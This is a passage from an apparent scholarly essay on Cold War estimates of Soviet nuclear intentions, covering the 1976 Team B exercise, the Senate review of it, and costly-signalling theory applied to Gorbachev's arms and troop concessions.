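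The interviews mostly contradict Pipes on whether Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war. Iurii Mozzhorin, who ran the main missile research institute, said he had told a defence ministry council in 1968 that the country could not win one even by striking first. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior adviser on doctrine, described a 1972 exercise in which a simulated American attack killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85 per cent of industry. When Brezhnev had to press a button for the simulated response, his hand shook and he asked several times whether it was definitely an exercise. The simulated death toll was four times the number of people the country lost in the Second World War, the figure Pipes had used to argue what Soviet leaders could bear.

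The interviewees also explained why officers kept writing about victory. Danilevich said that the authorities suppressed or altered studies of nuclear war's consequences to protect morale. Later models assumed that some warheads would miss or fail to explode, which made the results look more acceptable. Vitalii Tsygichko, who had modelled nuclear war for military intelligence, said that ideology required an official belief in victory, but that the General Staff never had a working definition of it. Burr and Savranskaya conclude that this evidence does not support Pipes's claim that the better-prepared country "could win and emerge a viable society." Pipes was not wholly wrong, however, since Danilevich admitted that until the early 1980s planners accepted that survival was possible, and the government spent heavily on shelters and food stocks.

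Pipes was more accurate about superiority. Tsygichko said that Soviet leaders sought superiority after reaching parity in the early 1970s, and that they officially adopted parity as their goal only after 1985. Danilevich agreed that they sought superiority and added that the Americans were doing the same. Garthoff was therefore probably wrong that Soviet leaders had given up the goal of superiority and regarded the balance as stable. They thought a technical advance could upset the balance at any time, and they felt safest when they were ahead. But Hines concludes that they wanted superiority mainly for security and influence, not to win a nuclear war.

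Pipes's prediction at Harvard was also partly right. A former head of nuclear testing told Hines that the Soviet Union eventually led in some respects, such as number of launchers, missile range and silo protection. It did not lead in accuracy, and Soviet analysts calculated that by the early 1980s better accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal.

Garthoff was right that Soviet leaders had accepted deterrence. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff, dated this to the late 1960s. Soviet officers seldom called their own policy deterrence. They spoke of "not allowing" the United States to believe it could attack without suffering a devastating reply, which amounts to the same thing. But, as Pipes had said, Soviet leaders never accepted that their own vulnerability was desirable.

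### Pre-emption and who decided

Pipes's account of pre-emption fits the 1960s better than the year he wrote it. Early Soviet missiles took five or six hours to fuel and another two or three to fit with warheads, so an American attack would have arrived before crews could launch them. Soviet planners therefore relied on striking first if they saw an attack coming. By the mid-1970s, crews could launch within about a minute of an order, so the Soviets could wait until American missiles were on their way.

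The change also followed a political argument. Andrei Grechko, the defence minister from 1967 to 1976, wanted large numbers of missiles and a pre-emptive strike. He compared waiting for an enemy attack to 1941, when Germany invaded by surprise. He blocked stronger silos and cancelled mobile missiles, both of which would have helped Soviet forces survive an attack. In July 1969 the Defence Council, the country's top body for military policy, decided in favour of forces that could survive an attack and strike back, but Grechko delayed the necessary programmes for years. An analyst who found pre-emption in a military journal of this period would have found a view that a powerful man really held but that the political leaders had begun to reject.

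The accounts of pre-emption partly conflict. Hines writes that the armed forces had a doctrine of pre-emption in the 1960s and never completely abandoned the option. Burr and Savranskaya, who also draw on a 1994 conference of former officials, write that pre-emption was never part of official doctrine and that the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, forbade even discussing it. Both accounts may be right if the military planned for something the government had not approved.

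Danilevich's testimony most strongly undercuts inferring intentions from military writings when it describes how little the officers who wrote about nuclear war had to do with the political leaders who would have decided whether to start one. He said that some theoretical works, plans and exercises did include a first strike on the United States, but that the political leaders never discussed carrying one out. After the 1972 exercise, they did not take part in another nuclear exercise before he left the General Staff in 1990, and they did not inquire seriously into its nuclear strategy.

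The interviews also weaken the link Pipes saw between the writings and the weapons. Several officials said that arms manufacturers, more than generals, determined how many missiles the country built. One factory director asked Dmitrii Ustinov, Grechko's successor, to take a few dozen missiles that the army did not need, because otherwise he could not feed his workers, and Ustinov did. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who had sponsored the study, was not fully persuaded, and officers had an interest in blaming industry. But if the officials' account is even partly right, a large arsenal was weak confirmation that Soviet leaders were carrying out a strategy for victory.

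### The opened war plans

After the Cold War, eastern European governments opened some of their military archives. East German records showed the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, practising the early use of nuclear weapons, and some analysts took this as proof of a policy of striking first. Hines and his colleagues thought these analysts had mistaken preemption for such a policy. In the exercises, NATO always prepared a nuclear attack first, and Soviet forces tried to hit NATO before it could launch.

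A Czechoslovak war plan of October 1964, which historians published in 2000, has the same structure. It begins with a NATO attack, then sends the Czechoslovak army through southern Germany into France, using nuclear weapons on the way. This confirms Garthoff's view that in a war the Warsaw Pact would have attacked westwards as early as it could, either just before a Western offensive or soon after one. Western analysts who warned that the Pact's forces were preparing for an offensive were right about the military plan.

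The assumption that NATO would attack first is weaker evidence. Officers who privately expected their own side to start the war might still have written that NATO would, especially in documents for allies who would have to fight. Garthoff notes that Soviet intelligence estimates, like American ones, always assumed that the other side would begin. The assumption fits the fear of an American first strike that many of Hines's interviewees described. The Soviet General Staff's own plans would show more, but they were not among the papers that the allies could open.

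## The Team B exercise of 1976

Pipes had argued his case inside the government before he published it in Commentary. In the second half of 1976 he led Team B, a panel of outsiders who studied the secret evidence behind the official estimate of Soviet nuclear forces to see whether it would support a more alarming one. This was an experiment in competitive analysis, which tests whether a second team given the same data reaches a different estimate.

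### How the exercise came about

The proposal came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders that included the physicist Edward Teller. Its members believed, as Wohlstetter had argued in public, that the estimates kept understating Soviet progress in strategic weapons. In August 1975 the chairman, Admiral George Anderson, asked President Ford to authorise a competitive analysis. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, doubted that an ad hoc group could produce a more thorough assessment than the agencies. With the support of all the agency heads, he suggested that the board first examine an estimate already under way. The board did so, found weaknesses and repeated its request in April 1976. George Bush, who had by then replaced Colby, consented. The main official account is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National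 Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978).

Bush and the board set up three panels. One examined the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another examined Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, and Pipes's examined Soviet objectives. All three were formally B Teams, but the name now usually refers to Pipes's panel. The A Team consisted of the agencies' own analysts, who had already begun the year's regular estimate and had to cover far more topics.

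Pipes's colleagues included the retired generals Daniel Graham and John Vogt, and the advisers included Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz, then an arms control official. In their report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives: An Alternative View*, they said openly that the organisers had picked them from analysts known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. They had twelve weeks, some of them less, and admitted that this was too little time and that the report suffered for it.

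According to the minutes in CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), the members met for the first time on 18 August and agreed to write a "lawyer's brief." Most offered to work one to three days a week. They also agreed that the official estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, such as the belief that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive. The library of documents that Pipes had ordered for them was not complete until the following Monday. The members had followed Soviet affairs for years and were familiar with the evidence, but they settled on a central criticism before they reviewed it together.

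### Hard data, soft data and mirror-imaging

Team B began with how the agencies collected evidence. Hard data are facts about military forces that satellites, listening posts and other technical means can establish with little room for argument. Soft data, such as military writings, speeches and most reports from spies, are incomplete and open to several interpretations. A photograph may be hard evidence that a missile silo exists but only soft evidence of why the Soviets built it.

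Because the Soviet Union was so closed, the agencies depended mostly on hard data, from which they could learn far more about Soviet weapons than about Soviet purposes. Yet nobody can judge what a weapon means for American security without some idea of what its owner wants. Team B argued that analysts who avoided this question in public still answered it privately, usually by assuming that the Soviets had American motives. The team called this habit, known as mirror-imaging, "perhaps the single gravest cause" of the agencies' errors. The reviewer of Kirtland's thesis had warned in 1956 about the same kind of unnoticed judgment.

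*Soviet Strategic Objectives* traces the motives that analysts projected onto Soviet leaders to the commercial outlook that Pipes would describe again in *Commentary*, the American belief in equality, and the oceans that had long protected the country from attack. Team B argued that analysts from such a country assumed Soviet leaders saw arms as a regrettable expense, wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, and would relax once they had them. The estimates did reflect these assumptions for years. In 1967 or 1968, the agencies first allowed that Moscow might want parity, and in 1974 and 1975 they began to treat superiority as a serious possibility.

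The agencies' staff largely accepted this charge. In February 1977, after checking the estimates back to 1960, they drafted an internal review, CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977). They found that soft data available in the 1960s showed that Soviet officers had considered a doctrine of assured destruction under Khrushchev and then dropped it. Analysts who had read this material closely and noticed that the Soviets thought of their missile force as an extension of artillery might have expected Moscow to want a great many missiles. The reviewers said the material was neglected because the agencies had cut back this kind of research in the late 1960s, specialists were hard to replace, and the readers of intelligence kept asking for hard facts.

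The same reviewers wrote that Team B's own view of Soviet aims was "asserted, not documented." Team B held that Moscow sought worldwide hegemony and, as a means to it, the greatest nuclear superiority it could get. In Team B's view, Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war but would rather use their arsenal to paralyse American power while they made gains by other means. Team B thought the threat might peak between 1980 and 1983, and that the Soviets might challenge vital Western interests by force within ten years.

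Having shown that analysts had wrongly assumed the Soviets were like Americans, Team B still had to establish what the Soviets were like. To do so, it adopted rules of evidence that favoured its conclusion. It treated what Soviet leaders told their own officials as sincere, reasoning that a dictatorship cannot mislead its administrators without disorganising them, and it treated milder remarks to Westerners as propaganda. It attributed past Soviet caution to military weakness and expected the Soviets to become less cautious as they grew stronger. Each rule is defensible alone, but together they meant that almost nothing a peaceful Soviet leader could say or do, short of cutting his forces, would have counted as evidence of peaceful intentions.

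Betts later identified another confusion, between the military and political sides of Soviet policy. In his view, Pipes compared American political aims with Soviet military plans, which hardly anyone denied were offensive, and passed over the evidence of restraint in Soviet political aims. The CIA minutes show that this question divided even Team B. On 8 September, Graham said the Soviets built forces to fight a war and got deterrence as a fringe benefit. Vogt disagreed. He said they would rather avoid war and had built forces strong enough to make Americans reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The final report called deterrence a "derivative function" of Soviet forces, which is close to Graham's view, and did not mention Vogt's doubts.

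### The Backfire bomber

Part Two of the report contains ten short papers on particular Soviet programmes. In the one on the Backfire, a new medium bomber, Team B expected the Soviets to build the aircraft in large numbers, "with perhaps 500 aircraft off the line by early 1984." The columnist Fareed Zakaria gives the actual figure for 1984 as 235, a little under half the forecast.

The agencies disagreed about whether the Backfire could attack the United States or was meant for targets in Europe and China. Most of them thought it could fly about 2,800 miles out and return without refuelling. A CIA study of twelve flights estimated the distance at roughly 1,850 to 2,100 nautical miles. Team B replied that the dispute made no practical difference, because every Backfire that had been seen could refuel in the air, and two refuellings would bring the United States within range even on the lowest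 estimate.

That was a sound point about capability. On intent, Team B acknowledged the evidence against an intercontinental role: the Soviets had few tankers, rarely practised refuelling with the Backfire, flew it on short missions and did not base it in the Arctic. It gave two reasons to expect such a role anyway. One was that the Soviets were also building the Fencer, a smaller aircraft well suited to European targets, and the combined numbers looked excessive for Europe and China alone. This argument depended on the forecast of 500, so it was much weaker once the Soviets had built fewer than half as many.

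The other reason was that the United States planned to send its own FB-111 against the Soviet Union, although that bomber's unrefuelled range was shorter than the lowest estimate for the Backfire. The comparison shows that range does not determine a bomber's purpose. But using it as evidence of Soviet plans is mirror-imaging, because it assumes Soviet practice would resemble American practice.

### Civil defence and economic limits

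Team B was right that the Soviets took civil defence seriously. Satellite photographs and emigrants' accounts pointed to new shelters, hardened factories and practice evacuations, which the team estimated cost about a billion dollars a year. The agencies had barely mentioned civil defence in their summaries until 1974, when they wrote that it could not prevent mass casualties and economic breakdown. Team B knew of no serious study supporting that claim.

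Team B's own estimate of how well the shelters would work was no better supported. *Soviet Strategic Objectives* said that the Soviets aimed to keep deaths in a nuclear war below 10 million, and that if they continued their efforts there was "no reason to believe" they would fail to hold casualties to an acceptable level. It relied on a 1969 Soviet manual and some calculations by the US Strategic Air Command. In the Soviet exercise of 1972, the simulated death toll was eight times the 10 million limit. The exercise came before much of the shelter building, and nobody has tested the shelters in a war, but it gave Soviet planners at least one result far closer to the agencies' statement than to the manual. The planners still thought the country could survive, so Team B was more accurate about what the Soviets believed than about how well the shelters would work.

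Team B could cite a large, admitted error in the agencies' economic estimates. For years the agencies had put Soviet military spending at 6 to 8 per cent of national output. Then a source who had seen the 1970 military budget revealed that it was twice their estimate. Team B concluded that the military had "an almost absolute first call" on resources and that the economy was unlikely to restrain Soviet nuclear forces in the foreseeable future.

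The new figure also supports a nearly opposite conclusion. Analysts had already used satellites to count most of the missiles, ships and aircraft, so the higher cost did not mean there were more of them. If the same forces cost twice as much as analysts had thought, Soviet industry was less efficient and the burden on the economy heavier, which put the country closer to the limit of what it could spend on its military. Team B described Soviet output as "large and expanding." Output grew slowly over the next decade, and in the late 1980s Gorbachev cut the armed forces partly to relieve the economy. For the years just after 1976, though, the team was probably right that civilian needs did little to restrain the military. Hines's story of the factory director who persuaded Ustinov to buy unneeded missiles suggests that economic pressure could even increase weapons purchases.

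### A missing anti-submarine system

Missile submarines were the part of the American arsenal most likely to survive a surprise attack, because the Soviets could not find them in the open ocean. The agencies judged that the Soviets had little chance of learning to do so within ten years. Team B objected that the Soviets had spent heavily since the mid-1960s on methods that did not rely on sound, such as detecting a submarine's wake or its effect on the earth's magnetic field.

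No such system had appeared. Team B wrote that its absence after so much spending was "difficult to understand" and could imply that the Soviets had already deployed one unnoticed. That passage does not mention the most obvious explanation, that the research had not worked.

Failing to see a system cannot make it more likely that one exists. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 per cent probability that the Soviets have deployed a detector. If he thinks he had an even chance of seeing signs of a deployed detector, and he sees none, the probability should fall to about 11 per cent. If he thinks the Soviets could hide it perfectly, the probability should stay at 20 per cent. Heavy spending may justify a higher starting probability, but the analyst should count it only once, before he looks. Team B's inference would have been unsound even if a hidden system had later turned up.

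Team B's narrower complaint has more merit. The chance of a Soviet success was not zero, and the agencies sounded confident about the result of research they admitted knowing little about. Team B sensibly asked for a review by neutral scientists with access to the Navy's closely held data. But its example of a breakthrough was a modest one, a magnetic detector that could sense a submarine from a mile or more, double the previous range. An aircraft flying at 300 miles an hour that detects everything within a mile on either side searches 600 square miles an hour. It would need almost 1,700 hours to search a million square miles of ocean, and the submarines would be moving during the search.

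The members had been more careful about another weapon that had not been found. At their 8 September meeting, they discussed whether Soviet missiles might fly on a low, flat path that would shorten the warning of an attack. Vogt asked why the Soviets would not want this, and Wolfowitz said that they tended to conceal important capabilities. Jasper Welch, an Air Force general, replied that they had little to gain by concealing this one. Graham warned against making intelligence officers prove a negative, and said they could reasonably expect to detect tests. None of the report's ten papers is devoted to the subject. If the team had applied Graham's standard to submarine detection, it would have asked what tests or equipment a working detector required and whether anyone should have seen them.

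### The threat of 1980 to 1983

Soviet troops fought in Afghanistan throughout these years, but the Soviet Union did not use force against the West's vital interests. Former officials recalled in Hines's interviews that Soviet leaders were by then giving up the option of striking first. Team B had called the early peak only a possibility and had written that Western rearmament could affect the outcome, so its defenders can credit the American build-up that began under President Carter. This makes the warning hard to judge, though the interviews give it little support.

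### The Senate committee's review

Early in 1978 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published a summary of its inquiry. The committee approved of the idea of outside review and found that the two technical panels had helped, because they and the agencies' analysts had listened to each other. The objectives panel had made some useful technical criticisms, but it and the analysts exchanged few views on the broader questions. The committee did not try to decide whose estimate of the Soviet Union was correct.

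The committee blamed the design for much of this. It found that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome of Pipes's panel. The panel had also spent much of its effort attacking old estimates, although the agreed task was to write alternatives to parts of the 1976 one. The agencies also contributed to the problem by sending fairly junior specialists to debate eminent and articulate opponents. Someone then leaked the results to the press, whose reports were garbled and one-sided. The committee wanted more outside reviews, by panels with a wider range of views.

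Three senators added their own comments. Gary Hart, a Democrat, called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the agencies already argued among themselves and could record dissents, and that the Defense Department had more people on the A Team than either the CIA or the State Department. He thought a worst-case analysis could be useful but should not replace the director's judgment of what was likely to happen.

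Daniel Patrick Moynihan, also a Democrat, saw nothing wrong with using a one-sided panel to find out why earlier estimates had erred in one direction. A similar exercise in 1962, he wrote, might have used people who had doubted the missile gap. But by 1962 satellites had already shown that the doubters were right. An official choosing a panel in 1959 would not have known which critics to invite, and a board worried about Soviet missiles would probably have invited those who believed in the gap. Moynihan's better suggestion was to judge each side by how well it predicted and explained events.

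Malcolm Wallop, a Republican, objected that the committee could not assess the quality of two estimates while refusing to ask which was accurate. He was right, although much of the answer could not yet be known in early 1978. He also rejected any suggestion that Pipes had written about Soviet intentions before looking at the data. The minutes are consistent with this, since agreeing on a criticism is different from drafting a conclusion. Wallop wanted separate teams to argue rival views as strongly as they could, while the committee preferred balanced panels.

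### The official estimate of December 1976

The agencies finished their own estimate as Team B finished its report. A newspaper claimed that Team B had reversed the official view, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found this incorrect. According to Wallop, the agencies now noted that the Soviets thought in terms of being able to win a war, but still measured both sides' forces by whether each could destroy the other in retaliation. Team B thought this measure missed the purpose of the Soviet build-up. It had also complained that the agencies did not take its warning about the early 1980s seriously in their drafts. The Senate committee found the finished estimate's discussion of Soviet objectives too brief to be useful.

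The 1976 estimate would probably have been somewhat more pessimistic than its predecessors even without Team B. In their 1975 estimate, before Pipes's panel met, the agencies had already written that Soviet forces went well beyond the minimum needed for deterrence, and had asked whether Moscow wanted some form of superiority. The CIA review of 1977 describes a slow change in the agencies' views in response to the evidence. Team B may still have strongly influenced the estimate, as the political scientist Joshua Rovner believes.

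### Later verdicts

Garthoff, writing after the government had declassified most of the records, concluded that nearly all of Team B's criticisms were wrong and that its corrections always made the danger seem greater. Anne Cahn, who worked at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from 1977 to 1980, said that "all of it was fantasy" and that the specific claims about weapons, examined one by one, were all wrong.

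These judgments fit the Backfire forecast and the reasoning about submarines, but they are too sweeping for the report as a whole. The agencies had indeed underestimated the Soviet military budget by half, their own reviewers upheld much of the mirror-imaging charge, and the later interviews support Team B's claim that Moscow wanted superiority.

Pipes said in 2003 that the team had addressed only one question, whether Soviet nuclear strategy differed from American strategy, and that events had "totally, completely" shown that it did. He has a good case on that question. But his report also contained claims about world hegemony, victory in a nuclear war, shelters, bombers and a dangerous period in the early 1980s, and the case for those is much weaker.

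More recent sympathisers defend the team mainly for its criticism of method. In the introduction to the National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B*, the editors credit it with exposing mirror-imaging and other faults that they believe still affect American estimates. Their excerpts include the team's assurance that it tried to be objective but omit the preceding sentence, which explains that the organisers chose the members for their sombre views. Bush himself came to think that the approach "lends itself to manipulation for purposes other than estimative accuracy."

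### What the exercise could test

The organisers asked whether someone could use the agencies' own data to make a good case that Soviet aims were more threatening than the agencies had estimated. Team B showed that experienced people could, which was useful evidence that the data supported more than one reading. Nobody asked a panel to argue for a milder view, though one made up of Garthoff's allies could probably have made a good case from the same data.

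The exercise could not show which reading of Soviet intentions was true. A panel chosen for its pessimistic view would almost certainly have written a pessimistic report whether Moscow was planning to fight and win a nuclear war or mainly afraid of one. The likelihood ratio of its overall verdict was therefore close to 1, and readers should have changed their minds only as far as the report's arguments and facts justified. The two teams also differed in outlook, seniority, time and the questions they answered, so nobody could tell how much of their disagreement came from the agencies' methods and how much from who was on each team.

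Missile accuracy suited this kind of contest better, because later evidence can reveal a missile's true accuracy. Even so, the panel's spokesman told Pipes's group that he had no data on the guidance systems of two of the newest missiles. The Senate committee praised the exchange between the technical experts but did not judge whether their conclusions were right.

A fairer experiment would have given two outside panels with opposite leanings the same files, time and questions, and required both to make dated forecasts, such as how many Backfire bombers the Soviets would have in 1984 and how many tankers to refuel them. Anyone could have scored the answers by then. The scores would have shown which panel's view of the Soviet Union led to better predictions, though they would not have settled whether Soviet leaders ultimately wanted a communist world, since that aim had no deadline.

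*Recommendations of Team "B"* proposed that each major estimate carry an annex reviewing the agencies' forecasts over the previous two to ten years, written by analysts who had not made those forecasts. It also recommended new panels of outside critics, perhaps every second year, with different members each time. It did not propose a similar review of the critics' own forecasts.

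## Costly signals and cheap talk

Team B dismissed the peaceful remarks that Soviet leaders made to Westerners, and its rules of evidence gave a Soviet leader few ways to show peaceful aims other than cutting his forces. Mikhail Gorbachev announced such cuts in December 1988. Since about 1970, political scientists and economists have worked out how much an observer should trust such statements and actions. Their answer depends mainly on how much a state with other intentions would lose by saying or doing the same thing.

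### When talk is cheap

Cheap talk is a statement that carries no penalty for the speaker, whether true or false. Most promises of peace are cheap talk. On 11 September 1962, the Soviet news agency TASS announced that the weapons going to Cuba were purely defensive. The Soviet government was secretly sending nuclear missiles, but it would have said the same thing if it had been sending only air defences. If an analyst thinks that a peaceful state has a 99 per cent chance of professing peace and an aggressor a 95 per cent chance, the likelihood ratio is 1.04. Hearing such a statement should then raise his probability that the state is peaceful from, say, 70 per cent to about 71 per cent.

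Cheap talk may still be true. When Brezhnev promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, Soviet leaders may have meant it, as former officers later said. Western governments were still right to infer little from the promise, because a leader who planned to strike first would have had at least as much reason to make it.

Threats are often more informative than promises, because a peaceful state that sounds hostile may frighten its neighbours into arming. But some threats are also weak evidence of intentions. In the autumn of 1950, China wanted to keep American troops away from its border, so Chou En-lai had a reason to threaten intervention whether or not China would carry it out.

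Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that talk can inform when the speaker and the listener want partly the same thing, but that the speaker usually has to be vague. Suppose an ally knows how many divisions it needs, while its protector knows only that any number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The protector wants to send exactly the number needed, and the ally wants ten more than that. The protector cannot trust an exact figure, because the ally would inflate it. It can trust a choice between "a few" and "many" if it sends 15 divisions for the first answer and 65 for the second. An ally that needs fewer than 30 prefers 15 to 65, and one that needs more than 30 prefers 65, so neither gains by lying. If the ally wanted 25 extra divisions or more, the protector would learn nothing from its answer.

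Adversaries have less in common, but they can learn from each other's statements when they bargain over several issues at once. Yoder describes a model by Robert Trager in which two states dispute two issues and neither knows which the other values more. Suppose a government values one city at 10 and another at 4. If it announces that it would fight only for the first, its chance of getting that city rises from 50 to 80 per cent, but its chance of getting the other falls from 50 to 10 per cent. On average, it gains 3 on the first city and loses 1.6 on the second. A government with the opposite priorities would gain 1.2 and lose 4, so it would not make the same announcement. According to Yoder, the United States made its commitment to Berlin easier to believe in the 1960s by acknowledging that it would back down over Czechoslovakia.

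The model works only if a government wants its priorities known, and a government with hidden ambitions does not. In the 1930s, Nazi Germany explained its expansion as an effort to reunite ethnic Germans. If that had been its only aim, it would have said the same thing and made many of the same demands. But in March 1939 German troops occupied Prague, which did little to serve that aim.

### Signals and indices

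In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis looked for evidence that is harder to fake. A signal, in his terms, is a statement or action whose meaning depends on an understanding between the parties, such as a diplomatic note or the recall of an ambassador. A deceiver can send one as easily as an honest government can. An index is behaviour that observers believe is inherently connected to what the actor can do or intends to do. A missile's test flight is an index of its range, and field hospitals near a border may be an index of a planned attack.

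An index is useful only if observers are right to believe that it is tied to the capability or intention they infer from it. An adversary who knows what they are watching can exploit that belief. The Soviets apparently did so at their 1955 air display, where Western observers took the number of bombers overhead as an index of how many existed.

A costly signal is an act that an actor with other intentions would lose too much by imitating. It may be a deliberate message, like a diplomatic note, but the observer has a reason to believe it even without trusting the sender.

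### What makes a concession convincing

Suppose a state is either peaceful or an aggressor, and its rival cannot tell which. Either type gains 5 if the rival believes it is peaceful, perhaps because the rival then spends less on defence. The state can make a concession that costs a peaceful state 2 and an aggressor 8, because the aggressor would be giving up forces it meant to use. The results are:

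peaceful state: 5 − 2 = 3

aggressor: 5 − 8 = −3

Only a peaceful state makes the concession, so the rival can safely believe that a state making it is peaceful. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, because the peaceful and aggressive types act differently and neither would gain by acting like the other.

If the aggressor's cost is only 4 and the rival still believes anyone who makes the concession, an aggressor gains 5 − 4 = 1 by making it. Both types therefore concede, and the rival can no longer tell them apart.

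A rival who understands this will be more suspicious, which makes imitation less rewarding. Suppose the rival initially thinks the two types equally likely, and the benefit of conceding is proportional to the rival's confidence that the state is peaceful, with 80 per cent confidence worth 4. In equilibrium, every peaceful state concedes and an aggressor concedes a quarter of the time. A concession then has a likelihood ratio of 4, which makes the rival 80 per cent confident, and the aggressor's gain of 4 equals its cost. A concession that some aggressors would also make may therefore still be fairly good evidence of peaceful intentions, but not proof.

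The size of a concession matters less than the difference between what the two types lose by making it. If both lose 2, both will make it, and if both lose 8, neither will. Even when a rival has given up a lot, an analyst still has to ask how much an aggressor would have lost by giving up the same thing.

A peaceful state may also find the convincing concession too costly. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe an optimistic school which holds that a rational, benign state should always be able to find a gesture costly enough to be credible but not too costly to risk. In the example, such a gesture would cost the peaceful state less than 5 and the aggressor more than 5. Yoder's later article gives reasons why there may be no such gesture. A state that cuts its army becomes more vulnerable to third countries as well as to the rival it wants to reassure.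 If a dangerous neighbour raises the peaceful state's cost from 2 to 6, the peaceful state, like the aggressor, will not make the concession, so withholding it is not evidence of hostility.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can make a signal costly. He can tie his hands by doing something that will hurt him only if he fails to follow through. For example, a president who publicly vows to defend an ally will look weak or incompetent to voters if he backs down. A leader can also sink costs by spending money at the outset that he cannot recover whatever happens next, as when he mobilises troops.

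A leader who means what he says can tie his hands with a public vow and expect to lose nothing, because he does not expect to back down. Suppose a bluffer would lose 6 in domestic support by backing down and gain 5 if the bluff succeeded. If he thinks there is an even chance that his opponent will call the bluff, his expected loss of 3 exceeds his expected gain of 2.5, so he should not bluff. An honest leader expects to lose no more from a strong vow than from a weak one, which is why Fearon argued that a half-hearted commitment can itself be a sign of weakness.

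Sunk costs can signal resolve even when determined and half-hearted states would pay the same amount, provided they value the result differently. If mobilising costs 3 and winning the dispute is worth 5 to a determined state but only 2 to a half-hearted one, only the determined state will pay. In Fearon's simple models, leaders never bluff with costly signals. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) shows that a state may sometimes bluff by mobilising, because mobilisation both costs money and makes the state more likely to win if war comes. An analyst should therefore treat troops at the border as evidence of resolve, but not as proof of it.

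Fearon mainly explains how a state shows that it will fight. Intelligence analysts often face the opposite question, whether a state will refrain from fighting, and Yoder finds fewer good signals of that. A public that punishes a leader for abandoning a threat may not punish him for abandoning a promise of restraint, especially if it distrusts the other country. Yoder cites experiments in which the domestic penalty for breaking an assurance was weaker than for breaking a threat, or absent. A peaceful state that scraps weapons to show its intentions also loses the use of them, a drawback that a determined state doesn't face when it buys weapons to show its resolve.

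Analysts may therefore have much better evidence that a state is determined than that it is peaceful, even if determined and peaceful states are equally common. If peaceful states often cannot prove their intentions without taking unacceptable risks, a shortage of reassuring signals is a poor reason to assume that a state is hostile.

### Gorbachev's concessions

Between 1987 and 1989, the Soviet Union made several concessions that Western governments could compare with what an aggressor would have done. An analyst applying the model first had to specify the kind of aggressor. NATO worried most about a Soviet Union preparing a rapid attack on western Europe.

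The treaty on intermediate-range missiles, signed in December 1987, required both superpowers to destroy their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviets destroyed 1,846 and the Americans 846. Even an aggressor could probably have accepted this larger sacrifice, because the Soviet Union kept its bombers and its intercontinental missiles, some of which it had long aimed at targets near its own borders. The treaty also eliminated the American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could have struck Soviet territory within minutes.

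The inspections were better evidence of Soviet intentions than the missile numbers were, because a government planning a surprise attack has more to lose from foreign inspectors than a peaceful one does. American inspectors visited Soviet missile bases and kept a permanent watch outside a missile factory at Votkinsk. But they could go only to the places the treaty specified, so an aggressor might have judged the risk acceptable.

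The withdrawal from Afghanistan, which began in May 1988 and ended in February 1989, was weaker evidence about Soviet intentions in Europe. About 100,000 Soviet troops had spent years in a war they were not winning, and even an aggressor might have wanted to leave and use the men and money elsewhere. Moscow also kept sending arms to the government in Kabul. The withdrawal did count against the idea that Soviet leaders would never give up a military commitment. It also suggested that they paid attention to the losses and expense of war, as some aggressors do.

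In his speech to the United Nations on 7 December 1988, Gorbachev promised to cut the armed forces by 500,000 men within two years without asking for anything in return. He also promised to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. In all, 50,000 men and 5,000 tanks would leave those countries, along with assault-landing and river-crossing units. Withdrawing these forces would have been the hardest of his concessions for a state preparing a rapid attack to make. Warsaw Pact war plans called for a fast advance westwards, which these forces would have begun, including the river crossings. If the Soviet Union expected to stay on the defensive, it needed them much less and would save money by disbanding them.

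When Gorbachev gave the speech, though, it was still mostly talk. Breaking such a public promise would have embarrassed him, but an aggressor might have accepted that. The evidence became strong over the next two years, as the tanks left and Western governments could count them. Even then, the promised cuts would have left the Warsaw Pact well ahead of NATO in tanks. By the Pact's own count, published in January 1989, it had about 59,000 and NATO about 31,000, and Gorbachev had promised to remove 10,000 from the European theatre as a whole.

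The cuts were also weaker evidence against an aggressor who was willing to wait. A Soviet leader who wanted to repair the economy first and threaten Europe ten years later could have disbanded old divisions and built better ones later. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of such cuts was 50 per cent from a peaceful government, 5 per cent from one planning an early attack and 30 per cent from one buying time. The likelihood ratio in favour of peace is then 10 against the early attacker but only about 1.7 against the patient one. The cuts should have greatly reassured an official who feared an attack the following year, but should have reassured one who feared a Soviet revival much less. The two officials could have disagreed sharply without either making a mistake.

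Yoder's doubts about good behaviour as a signal apply mainly to rising states, which is one reason to worry less about the patient aggressor. The Soviet Union was in relative decline, so a plan to wait would have depended on reforms that might fail. A declining state's later intentions also matter less, because other states become less vulnerable to it over time.

The withdrawal of 5,000 tanks from central Europe also reduced the damage the Soviet army could do in a surprise attack, even if Gorbachev was lying or a hardliner replaced him. Many of the best signals of peaceful intent are convincing because they reduce capability, so an analyst who distrusts all judgments of intent can still take them into account.

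In the autumn of 1989, the Soviet Union let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall without sending in its troops. An aggressor would have found this much harder to accept than any of the three earlier moves, because it meant giving up the territory from which an attack on the West would have started. Archival evidence is needed to establish how far American officials had reasoned this way by then.

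### Experiments on how people read signals

The models describe what a careful observer should infer. Researchers have used survey experiments to test whether people, including some politicians, actually respond to signals this way.

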